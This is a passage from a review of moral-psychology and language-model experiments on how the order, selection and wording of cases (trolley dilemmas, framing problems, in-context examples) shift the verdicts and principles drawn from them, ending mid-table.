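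Another 40 adults learned that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. They were less certain about the green barn. Their average rating of its permissibility was 4.02, not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, and on a separate question they leaned against calling the visit forbidden. But 23 of the 33 children aged 4 to 6 who heard the obligations said that it was not okay to enter the green barn. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may enforce norms strictly, and that adults in a less individualistic culture might also take obligations as limits on what else they may do.

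The inference about the green barn is reasonable if the person who wrote the rules knew all of them and chose the most informative ones to mention. A teacher who wanted to keep mice out of most barns would do better to list the few they may enter. The same assumption could mislead readers of a constitution based on records of bad behaviour. It would consist mostly of prohibitions, so readers might assume it permits whatever it doesn't mention, when its drafters may have had no cases on that subject. A constitution based on approved answers might seem more restrictive than its drafters intended. But the barn experiments started from finished rules, so they do not show how often drafters write prohibitions after seeing bad cases.

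### One dilemma against a principle

Participants in the experiments described so far had no prior view of the rule. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, examined a principle that most people already accept, that in life or death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". The counterexample was the Transplant dilemma, in which someone must decide whether to take one person's organs to save five dying patients. Almost everyone thinks taking the organs would be wrong.

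In the first experiment, 195 adults judged six short stories online. The last story was Transplant for one group and a story with no moral content for the control group. Both groups then rated their agreement with the principle on an unmarked slider, scored from 0 to 100. About six hours later, 67 participants returned and rated the principle again among other statements. Among these 67, the Transplant group's agreement was 0.79 standard deviations lower than the control group's immediately after the stories and 0.59 lower after the delay.

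The second experiment began with 373 people, and 117 remained in the final sample. Horne and colleagues reported the probability that a randomly chosen member of the control group agreed with the principle more than a randomly chosen member of the Transplant group, where 50% would mean no difference. This probability was about 82% immediately and 80% after the delay. Some participants rated the principle only after the delay, so they had no earlier answer to stay consistent with. For them the probability was 67%, a smaller but still reliable difference, based on about 26 people in each group.

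About two thirds of the participants in each experiment did not come back. Their immediate ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did, which somewhat reduces the concern that dropout biased the results. It is also unclear whether participants' moral beliefs changed. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not at first have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person. For them, Transplant may have made clear what the principle implies without changing their moral beliefs. In either case, the principle would lose support in a drafting meeting. The results do not show what participants would have put in its place, because they only rated a principle that the researchers had written.

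### Are these shifts errors?

Nichols argues in *Rational Rules* that important parts of ordinary morality have rational credentials because people acquire them through rational inference. On this view, a person who infers a narrow rule from narrow examples has made no mistake, and different examples could properly lead the same person to a wider rule. May quotes Nichols as saying that we might be able to move people to more inclusive moralities "by giving them different evidence".

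Partington and colleagues apply a similar standard to experiments, comparing participants' answers with what the evidence makes probable. This is fairer than comparing them with chance, because even an unbiased learner should prefer a parochial rule after seeing violations from only one group. Earlier researchers had often made the comparison with chance and read that preference as tribal bias. By the fairer standard, the adults on the island were, if anything, too reluctant to infer parochial rules.

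That verdict assumes that the examples were representative. If the person who made the video had looked for violations only among the Glerks, four Glerk violators would be no evidence that Hibbles may wear ribbons, and the participants' reluctance would have been justified. The narrow inference from acts that cause an outcome also assumes representative examples. In addition, nobody can check the participants' answers against a true rule, because the evidence fitted several rules and the experiment did not designate one as correct.

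Transplant is different because one sound counterexample, however it was chosen, is enough to refute a principle that contains the word "always". Participants who lowered their agreement were therefore responding to a real conflict between their verdict and the principle. How representative the case is matters again when people decide what to believe instead. If situations like Transplant are rare, "usually save the most lives" could still be a good rule, but a team that had studied ten such dilemmas and few other cases might reject it altogether.

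*Learning social rules* raises a more basic objection. It accepts that narrow learning makes sense for arbitrary rules, and even for legal ones, but argues that people should ask what a moral rule is for. They may then find that the rule serves its purpose badly, as a law with a loophole does, and extend it to cases they were not shown. For instance, if a rule against leaking private data exists to protect people from exposure, it is hard to see why a system should stand by when it could easily prevent a leak. Considering a rule's purpose could correct for a poor set of examples, provided that people agree on the purpose. Someone who thinks the rule is also meant to limit what the system is responsible for would have a reason to keep it narrow.

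An overhypothesis can also be accurate about human rules but a poor guide to rules for AI systems. In *Outcome-Based Rules, Punishment, and Fairness*, Nichols points out that people easily learn outcome-based rules in experiments, and asks why most actual norms are still act-based. One explanation he considers is that norms help groups coordinate punishment, and violations of act-based rules are easier to detect. A developer that records everything its system does might have less need for rules whose violations are easy to detect, but its drafters would still bring expectations they formed from human rules.

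All of these experiments were short, and participants worked alone, without the discussion and redrafting that go into a constitution. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of order. Partington and colleagues drew the violators from the same group in both of a participant's trials, so no participant saw Glerk violators before Hibble violators or the reverse. Horne and colleagues always put Transplant last of the six stories, directly before the next task. It might have had less effect if it had come first.

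## Experiments on the order and wording of moral dilemmas

Unlike Horne and colleagues, several researchers have deliberately reversed the order of their cases, mostly using Switch and Push. Nearly all of them measured participants' verdicts on the cases, but very few then asked about a principle.

### Switch after Push

In 2009 the psychologist Tania Lombrozo studied how people's explicit moral commitments affect their answers to trolley problems. Participants thought it less permissible to turn the switch if they had already judged the case of pushing a person in front of the trolley. Lombrozo did not discuss this result further.

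Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, compared this finding with several others and noticed that people judged the more acceptable act more harshly after the less acceptable one, but did not judge the less acceptable act more leniently after the more acceptable one. In an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, for example, 94% of participants accepted turning the switch when that case came first, but only 78% did when it came after Push. The share who accepted pushing hardly differed between the two orders (46% and 48%).

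Wiegmann and colleagues then tried to make the effect as strong as possible. They suspected that people are more likely to carry a verdict from one case to the next when the cases are similar, so they placed three intermediate cases between Push and Switch, each slightly different from the one before. Fifty participants read about a train heading for three workers and rated, from 1 to 6, whether an employee should save them by an act that would kill someone else. Half started with Push and ended with Switch, and the other half read the cases in reverse order. The average rating for Switch was 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. The average for Push was 2.16 in both orders.

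The order of the cases reversed the majority verdict on Switch. Of the 25 people who judged Switch first, 17 agreed with turning the switch, and of the 25 who judged it last, 17 disagreed. Another 100 people had each judged only one of the five cases. Their ratings were close to those of the group that began with Switch, so the difference came from starting with Push, which changed the verdicts people gave on later cases.

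Teams that draft principles often test a rule by varying one case a little at a time, which produces this kind of sequence. A team that begins with the worst variant may condemn acts it would have permitted if it had started with another.

### Why one verdict moves more than the other

The simplest explanation is that people want to appear consistent. Switch and Push involve the same numbers of deaths, so someone who has condemned one may feel awkward about approving of the other. But someone who has approved of Switch should then feel the same pressure to approve of Push, yet most people still don't.

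Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. Someone who forbids pushing may settle on a rough reason, such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and apply it to later cases, while someone who permits turning the switch may not think of a reason at all. If this is right, people draw a principle from the first case they condemn, and that principle causes the order effect on their later verdicts.

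Lanteri and colleagues proposed instead that Push provokes a strong emotional reaction, which keeps the verdict on Push steady and influences the next one. Or Push may draw attention to something people had overlooked in Switch. Sam Rickless, commenting on a blog post about these experiments, suggested that people who see Switch first notice mainly that the bystander diverts a threat, while people who see it after Push notice mainly that the bystander acts. Wiegmann and colleagues did not design their experiment to decide between such explanations.

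Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, tested two of them, consistency and attention, in five experiments with 1,023 participants. In the first, 199 people imagined being a judge and decided whether a hospital patient who wanted to die could lawfully end his life on the premises, so that his organs could go to two people who would otherwise die. Among those who judged a patient with multiple sclerosis first, 61 of 98 granted his application, compared with 39 of 101 among those who had already judged a patient with depression. Few people granted the application of the patient with depression in either order. This is the same asymmetry as with Switch and Push.

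In the next pair of cases, starving sailors in a lifeboat killed and ate one of the crew. In one case they drew lots and the captain lost, and in the other the captain and the mate secretly decided to kill the apprentice. People who had already judged the lottery case were harsher on the killing of the apprentice. Their average rating of how reasonable the defence was, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 51.5 to 36.2. In a repeat of this comparison, the share who would convict rose from 71% to 92%. A wish to appear consistent cannot explain why people moved away from their verdict on the lottery case.

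The lottery case may have made people realise that the sailors had a fairer option. Troop and Lagnado tested this by having a prosecutor mention the option to people who saw only the apprentice case. The conviction rate was 75%, barely above the 71% without the remark. A brief remark may be too weak a substitute for judging a whole case, but the result still counts somewhat against the idea that the earlier case simply points out a consideration people had missed. Neither explanation accounts for both pairs, so it is hard to predict in which direction a new pair of cases will shift people's judgments. In both pairs, though, judgments of one case shifted much more than judgments of the other. Participants' own accounts were not much help either, since 61% of those in the first lifeboat experiment thought that the earlier case had not influenced them.

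### From verdicts to a principle

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran the most direct test of whether order also affects principles. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. In an early account of the study, Cushman and Greene (2011) put the number of philosophers at about 280.

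Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to judge pairs of cases on three subjects, varied the order of the cases within the pairs, and asked about general principles at the end. The cases on double effect were Switch and Push. The cases on moral luck involved the same conduct turning out well or badly by chance, such as a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl. The cases on acts and omissions compared doing something with failing to act, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning person or failing to offer one.

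Schwitzgebel (2011) reports that people were more likely to rate Switch and Push the same when they saw Push first, because their rating of Switch then tended to drop to match their rating of Push. The effect was about as large among philosophers as in the other groups.

| Group | Rated both cases alike, Switch first | Rated both cases alike, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
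| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |

The question about double effect, which did not mention trolleys, was whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing a death as a side effect of saving them. Answering "worse" counted as endorsing the doctrine. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed it, against 46% of those who saw Push first (p = .02). Both groups had read all the cases by then, so they had the same evidence. If the estimate is right, at least 16% of the philosophers would have answered differently had they seen the two cases in the other order.

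The gap was larger when the analysis also included the order of the moral luck cases. Of the philosophers who saw both pairs in the order that encourages people to rate the cases differently, 70% endorsed double effect, compared with 28% of those who saw both pairs in the opposite order. For philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

These larger figures deserve less confidence than the first comparison. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted that the order of the moral luck cases would affect answers about double effect. If equal numbers of philosophers saw each of the four combinations of orders, the reported percentages would mean that the moral luck pair shifted endorsement by about 26 points on average, more than the 16 points for Switch and Push. It would be strange if cases about drunk drivers affected a principle about trolleys more than the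 trolley cases did. Perhaps they made people generally more or less willing to draw distinctions, but chance could produce much the same result.

The order of Switch and Push did not shift the non-philosophers' answers in the predicted direction. Schwitzgebel suspects many of them did not connect the abstract question with stories they had read much earlier. Philosophers did make the connection, and he thinks some of them then chose a principle to rationalise verdicts that the order had influenced.

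Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, asked how this differs from a respectable method in ethics, in which philosophers look for the principle that must underlie their judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle chosen afterwards may well be true, but that if philosophers' endorsements depend on something they would not accept as a reason, this suggests they have not based their verdicts on principles. Pierce's question matters for anyone who derives principles from cases, because they too must fit principles to verdicts. Philosophical training may make people better at this, in which case trained drafters would write principles that reproduce any skew in the verdicts more closely.

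### The second study

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to replicate the result with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, all with graduate degrees. They invited people from American university departments they had not contacted for the first study. Each participant rated two cases in random order, Switch and either Push or a new case called Drop, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

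The design gave expertise and reflection a good chance to help. Half of the participants received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. They also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. This group spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the rest.

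Order still affected the verdicts. The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for Push also moved in this larger sample, but only from 5.5 to 5.2. The share of participants who rated the two cases the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push did.

Participants told to reflect drew more distinctions between the cases, but order influenced them just as much. Philosophers showed about the same order effects as other academics. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they already had a stable opinion about it. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike when Switch came first, compared with 56% when Push or Drop came first. The gap was smaller among the other philosophers (42% and 52%), though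 the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

The effect on the principle did not replicate. Among philosophers, 59% of those who saw Switch first supported double effect, compared with 62% of those who saw Push or Drop first, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The 95% confidence interval ran from 12 points in the opposite direction to 6 points in the predicted one, which excludes an effect as large as the original 16 points, at least under the conditions of the second study. Among the other academics, the figures were 51% and 58%, again opposite to the prediction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had no explanation for this but mention that they had seen the same thing in 2012.

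However, conditions had changed. Half of the philosophers saw Drop instead of Push, half were told to reflect, and some knew about the earlier research on philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore looked separately at those who saw Push, had no instructions to reflect and did not know the research, which left only 66 philosophers. Of the 40 who saw Switch first, 22 (55%) endorsed double effect, as did 14 of the 26 who saw Push first (54%).

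The observed difference was one point, with a confidence interval from −26 to +23 points. That range includes the original effect, no effect, and a large effect in the opposite direction. A comparison of this size would detect a true difference of 16 points only about one time in four, and a reliable test would need roughly 150 philosophers in each group. The subgroup result is no evidence that the order mattered, but it is too imprecise to show that the original effect was a fluke.

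Across the two full studies, the average effect is roughly 3 points in the predicted direction, with an interval from −5 to 10, when the more precise study is given more weight. But the two estimates differ by 19 points, more than chance would usually produce. Either the first result was partly luck or the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Schwitzgebel and Cushman favour the latter explanation and suggest that the surrounding cases may have made the difference. The second study contained no moral luck cases, so it did not retest the contrast between 70% and 28%.

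### A trapdoor instead of a push

In Drop, someone stops the runaway boxcar by pulling a lever that opens a trapdoor and drops a person in front of it. The person's death is as much a part of the rescue as in Push, so the two cases are alike under double effect, but in Drop nobody lays hands on the victim. Participants rated Drop (4.5) less harshly than Push (5.3), so the gap between Drop and Switch (3.7) was smaller than the gap between Push and Switch.

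Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that people who saw a wide gap between their two verdicts would use the doctrine of double effect to explain it, even if the bodily contact had caused part of the gap. Among the other academics, as expected, 60% of those who had seen Push endorsed the doctrine, against 50% of those who had seen Drop (p = .005). Among philosophers, the figures were 63% and 57%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

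This selection effect is a particular problem for people who derive principles from cases. Push differs from Switch in at least two ways, one of which is physical contact, and a person who attributes the whole difference in their judgments to one of them will give the corresponding principle too much support. Adding Drop would help to separate the two, because a team could then see how much of its objection disappears when the physical contact is removed.

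Physical contact also probably distorts people's judgments, although some people might say that contact really matters. Schwitzgebel (2013) reports that in another study 83% of philosophers and 73% of non-philosophers gave the same rating to Push and Drop, which differ in whether there is physical contact. Most people who see both cases, then, do not treat contact as morally important, and they would presumably not accept it as a reason to endorse a doctrine about harm as a means.

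For the second principle in the 2015 study, participants said whether helping several people by harming one in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than, worse than or the same as doing so less personally. Philosophers who had seen Push judged personal harm less favorably than those who had seen Drop (p = .02). Among those who had seen Drop, 32% said better, 58% the same and 10% worse. Among those who had seen Push, the figures were 22%, 63% and 16%. The order of the cases had no detectable effect on the philosophers' answers, and neither the order nor the choice of case clearly affected the other academics' answers.

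This result is harder to call skew, because Push is an example of personal harm and Drop is not, so people who had read Push had something relevant to think about when they answered. The evidence for it is also weaker. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the effects of order and of case on two principles in two groups, which makes eight comparisons. After a strict correction for eight comparisons, the result for double effect among the other academics would remain statistically significant, but the result for personal harm among philosophers would not.

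### "Die" and "saved"

The same participants also judged two cases that test wording. Both are versions of the Asian disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1981. In one of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's versions, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Under Program A, 200 people will be saved. Under Program B, there is a one in four chance that all 800 will be saved and a three in four chance that nobody will. Both programs save 200 people on average. The other wording describes the same programs by how many people will die, so Program A means 600 deaths.

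In the first of these cases they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky program under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Neither reflection, familiarity with framing effects, nor claimed expertise on them reduced the effect. This fits with a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger, which found no significant difference between groups of participants in the size of framing effects.

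Every participant then saw a similar case, about a nuclear meltdown or a disease, with the opposite wording. Their answers to this second case were closer to an even split than those of people who saw the same wording first. Seeing both wordings may therefore weaken the effect of each, although some people may have stuck with their first choice.

The 47-point shift is much larger than any of the shifts in endorsement of a principle, but it concerns only verdicts. A team that collected only cases worded in terms of deaths would find a large majority for taking the risk, while one that collected only the "saved" versions would find a majority against it. The two teams would probably draft different rules about risk, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not test this, because they did not ask participants for a general rule about when to gamble with lives.

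### Could the shifts be reasonable?

Some critics doubt that participants made any mistake. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the safe program is better under the first wording than under the second, so it makes sense to switch programs. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected the second case as much as the first, and that experts on framing effects presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact. They allow that some other reasonable interpretation may exist.

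Horne and Livengood distinguish answers people give while working through the cases from answers they give after seeing all of them. Most experiments measure the first kind, so they cannot rule out that people who judged Switch after Push had learned something from Push. Schwitzgebel thinks experts are unlikely to have learned anything new from such familiar cases. He also points out that the question about double effect came after all the cases, so learning from one of them cannot explain a difference in the answers to that question.

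Many researchers have reproduced the effect on verdicts, though some of it could be reasonable learning. The effect on the principle is much harder to justify as reasonable learning, but it failed to replicate in the only large retest described here.

Regina Rini raised a different puzzle about the 2012 study, which is why philosophers would show order effects at all. Peter Singer has written for decades about whether people who would save a drowning child must also give to the global poor, so he would already have an answer if someone asked him. Philosophers who know the trolley problem should likewise remember their view, whatever the order of the cases. Rini infers that the philosophers who showed order effects probably had no settled view. If they don't rely on these intuitions in their work, the finding doesn't undermine philosophers who do.

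Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed part of their second study to test whether philosophers with stable opinions were less susceptible to the order and wording of the dilemmas, and found that those who reported a stable opinion were no less susceptible. Rini was not fully persuaded, because professionals may be reluctant to describe their opinions as unstable unless assured that there is no shame in it. An experiment on philosophers who build theories on these very cases and consider their intuitions reliable would settle the matter, but there may be too few of them to run one.

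There is a little evidence on whether order affects published philosophy. Michael Otsuka suggested in 2008 that philosophers accept turning the trolley in one well-known variant partly because Thomson introduced it alongside Switch. When Otsuka presented a similar variant to students after a case like Push, most of those who gave an opinion judged it impermissible. In a preliminary, informal check of published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw no strong relationship between the order in which a paper presents the cases and the view its author defends. This gives some reason to doubt that order effects survive months of writing and criticism.

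A commenter on Schwitzgebel's reply made the related point that philosophers hardly ever judge several cases in quick succession without any context or guiding question. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about philosophy as a profession. It applies less to teams that draft principles from cases, because annotators and workshop participants often judge one short case after another.

### Does expertise protect against other biases?

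In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) looked beyond order and tested five known biases on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl can divert it with loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants said whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the five being saved in one version of the question and the fisherman being killed in the other. In both versions, participants had already read about both outcomes.

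Across all five cases, wording influenced both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat larger among laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. Philosophers showed a clear effect only in a version of the disease problem, while laypeople also showed one in the shark case. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that moral philosophers have a real advantage with some biases, though nobody can predict which ones.

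Even this modest conclusion may be too strong. When Schwitzgebel asked about the number of tests, Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests, but would still bet on a successful replication. Also, finding a significant effect in one group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ. A team could reasonably hire philosophers for their skill in analysing arguments, but it should not expect them to be unaffected by the order or wording of its cases.

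### How stable are verdicts from week to week?

Order effects are harder to interpret if people often change their verdicts for no apparent reason, and would be less worrying if those verdicts were otherwise firm. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas, including Transplant and a version of Push, and to judge them again about a week later. Each person saw the cases in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed.

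The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Helzer and colleagues had found the same figure in an earlier study and called the judgments "highly consistent". About half of the ratings changed, but most changes were small. In 14% of cases the person moved from one side of the scale to the other, and in another 11% they moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. The remaining three quarters stayed on the same side. People reversed 8% of their verdicts on Transplant and 20% on the least stable dilemma.

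Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that these reversals came from people thinking the cases over and finding better reasons. They brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. People who had changed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again, although a considered change of mind should tend to last. Less than a fifth of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds through thought or discussion. Some of the changes may be measurement error, as when a participant reads carelessly or clicks on a slightly different point of the scale.

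At this rate, one person who judged 200 such dilemmas would reverse about 28 verdicts within a week, even if the order and wording stayed the same. A principle that rests on three or four of one person's verdicts could therefore appear or vanish by chance. Asking more people reduces this instability because their changes largely cancel out, but it does not reduce an order effect if everyone on the panel sees Push before Switch.

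## Experiments on language models given examples and dilemmas

Language models now do much of the work of distilling principles from cases. A model can look back over its whole prompt at any point, so the first case is still available when it reaches the last. But experiments so far give little evidence that models treat cases more evenly than a committee would. Most of these experiments measure either how accurately a model answers questions after seeing examples or which verdicts it gives on moral dilemmas, and hardly any concern principles.

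### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If a prompt contains several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review, the model will usually continue with the right label. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, stay the same, so what it learns from the examples doesn't carry over to other prompts. As in distilling principles from cases, the model has to pick up what the examples have in common, but it applies the pattern without writing it down.

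In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the choice of examples affects accuracy more than their order. For each task, such as sorting news articles by topic or solving maths problems, they drew ten sets of examples and arranged each set in ten random orders. They scored the resulting 100 prompts on the same 500 test questions. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano.

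Li and colleagues measured the effect of order by keeping a set of examples fixed and calculating the standard deviation of accuracy across its ten orders. To measure the effect of selection, they kept the order fixed by sorting every set alphabetically and rearranging each in the same way, then calculated the standard deviation across the ten sets. The standard deviation averaged 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across sets, so replacing all the examples changed accuracy only about 14% more than shuffling them. With a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the best and worst of ten orders would typically differ by about six points.

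The two measures overlap because replacing the examples also puts a new example in every position. If accuracy depends on which example comes last, some of the 2.3 points is due to order. Selection mattered 9% more than order when the model chose from a fixed list of labels, but 46% more when it had to write out an answer, which is closer to drafting a principle.

Li and colleagues found a good order by trying up to 128 of them on separate questions with known answers. But the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another. A team distilling principles would therefore probably have to repeat the search for each new collection of cases. It would also need a way to score the principles, which can't be checked against known answers as maths problems can.

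### When one kind of example dominates

The mix of examples can also mislead a model. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models tasks marked by invented symbols. An asterisk meant "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign meant "swap the two words". The prompt contained examples of each operation alone and a few of both together, and the model then had to perform both on a new pair of words.

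Extra examples of the single operations usually made the models worse at the combined task, although they should have helped. When the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30, the accuracy of one older model, Llama-13B, fell by 7.5%. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and they were more likely to choose a particular operation the more examples of it they were given. Liu and colleagues shuffled the examples and averaged the results over four orders, so order is unlikely to explain them.

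A prompt for distilling principles could have the same weakness. If it contained thirty simple cases about privacy and five in which privacy conflicts with someone's safety, a model might treat the five as just more privacy cases. Word puzzles are only weak evidence that this would happen, but a team could test for it by removing some of the simple cases and seeing whether the principle changes.

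The task in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) is closer to drafting principles, because the model outputs a set of rules. Graus had GPT-5.1 turn articles of Dutch environmental law into decision tables, which determine, for example, whether someone needs a permit. Each prompt contained the legal text and one worked example from elsewhere in the law. Graus ran the task five times for each of 95 targets, with a different example each time, and compared the results with tables that experts had written for a government website.

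The more alike the five examples were, the more the five results varied in quality (a rank correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match). Graus suggests that similar examples may reinforce patterns that do not suit the target. When the prompt also specified which facts the tables should take as inputs and which outcomes they could produce, the correlation fell to 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance.

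The five examples never appeared in the same prompt, so this result does not show that a uniform list of cases makes a model erratic. The study also used two types of decision table, and each example came from the same type as its target. If one type had both more uniform examples and less predictable results, that alone could produce a correlation. The effect of specifying inputs and outcomes is more useful to people who write principles. If a team decides beforehand which features of a case may count and which verdicts are possible, an unlucky example may have less influence.

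Graus also ran some of the generated tables on every possible combination of inputs. Of the tables that closely resembled the experts' in structure, 36% gave the same answer as the experts' tables on fewer than half of the inputs. The table for a wind turbine's noise report scored 0.85 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, but its answers matched only 30% of the time. Two sets of principles could likewise look similar but lead to different verdicts.

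### Long lists of cases

A team may give a model hundreds of cases at once and ask what they have in common. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, studied a simple version of this task. They gave 15 models lists of 2,000 short texts, such as film reviews, and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. In each list, 1,100 texts had one label and 900 had the other. Each text was easy to classify on its own, and their order did not affect the right answer.

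Chen and colleagues arranged each list of texts in seven ways, for instance with all the majority texts at the beginning, middle or end. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst arrangements, and for some the gap was about 90 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, and GPT-5.4 nano's was 70 points. Models were generally most accurate when the majority came first, and more than half were least accurate when it was in the middle.

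Picking the best and worst of seven arrangements after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates the gaps, especially since most arrangements had at most 30 runs per model. But the effect was consistent in direction and still visible in lists of only 100 texts.

The models' written reasoning suggests a cause. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces from four models that had answered wrongly. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through the texts from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. A model that did this would always be right when the majority came first and always wrong when it came in the middle or at the end, because at least the first 450 texts would then have the minority label. On a shuffled list, it would be right about 92% of the time.

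Shuffling would therefore prevent the worst errors in counting, but the model could still miss rare cases. Suppose three of 2,000 conversations show a chatbot failing to warn someone of a danger. In about 73% of random orders, none of the three would be among the first 200, so a model that read only those 200 could not propose a rule about warnings.

Better instructions did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues tried telling three models to process every text, suggesting that they count in groups and add up the totals, and letting them write their own instructions. Large gaps remained with each approach. A team could instead have the model classify each case in a separate prompt, then use ordinary software to count the labels. This would remove the effect of order on the count, but the model would still need to see several cases together to find a principle that covers them.

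### Moral verdicts and the form of the question

Studies of moral verdicts usually give a model one dilemma at a time and change how the prompt presents it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Another model then rewrote the posts in ways meant to preserve the conflict, and the four models judged them again.

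| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Rewritten in the first person, without the forum's vocabulary | 21.3% |
| Rewritten in the third person, without the forum's vocabulary | 27.3% |
| Same post, but the model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
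| Same post, with the instructions in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Same post, with no instructions to judge | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the effect of small edits mostly to noise, because when the models judged an unchanged post three times, their verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases. But a disagreement among three answers is more likely than a single new answer differing from the usual verdict. Noise alone would probably change only 3% to 6% of verdicts, so even trivial edits may have had a small effect.

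They attribute the larger effect of the rewritten posts to point of view. But the forum's posts were already in the first person, and a first-person rewrite still changed 21.3% of verdicts, so much of the effect must come from something else, such as the loss of the forum's vocabulary and its usual closing question. A model may judge a post more as the forum's users would when the text resembles the forum's posts. If so, a team that standardises the style of its cases before asking for verdicts could change those verdicts.

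The form of the question seems to matter at least as much, though the table overstates its relative effect. For the last three rows, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a smaller sample with equal numbers of the four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The 55% also includes some noise from classifying free-form answers, since two people who categorized a sample of them agreed only 66% of the time.

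Even so, the models blamed the narrator much more often when they had to give a verdict before explaining it (38% of cases) than when they simply received the post (9%). Without instructions to judge, they mostly offered support and practical advice. A team that collected verdicts from such conversations would find far fewer examples of people behaving badly, even though the stories were the same.

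Much smaller changes in form can matter too. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' verdicts were highly sensitive to whether two options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments no longer stood.

### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

Switch and Push show how the wording of a question could affect a principle. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in Switch and push the man in Push. With o1-mini, the newer model, which works through a problem before answering, the answer was yes 99% of the time for Switch and 40% for Push. With GPT-4o, it was yes 42% of the time for Switch and 0% for Push. These results raised the possibility that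 models become more utilitarian, meaning more likely to recommend causing harm for the greater total good, as their reasoning improves.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the study with four models and varied the prompt. The original prompt named the dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested "Yes or No". One variant reversed the order of the two answer words, another described the situation in full, and another asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of yes answers from 100 requests for each combination.

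| Case and model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" | Situation described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Push, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
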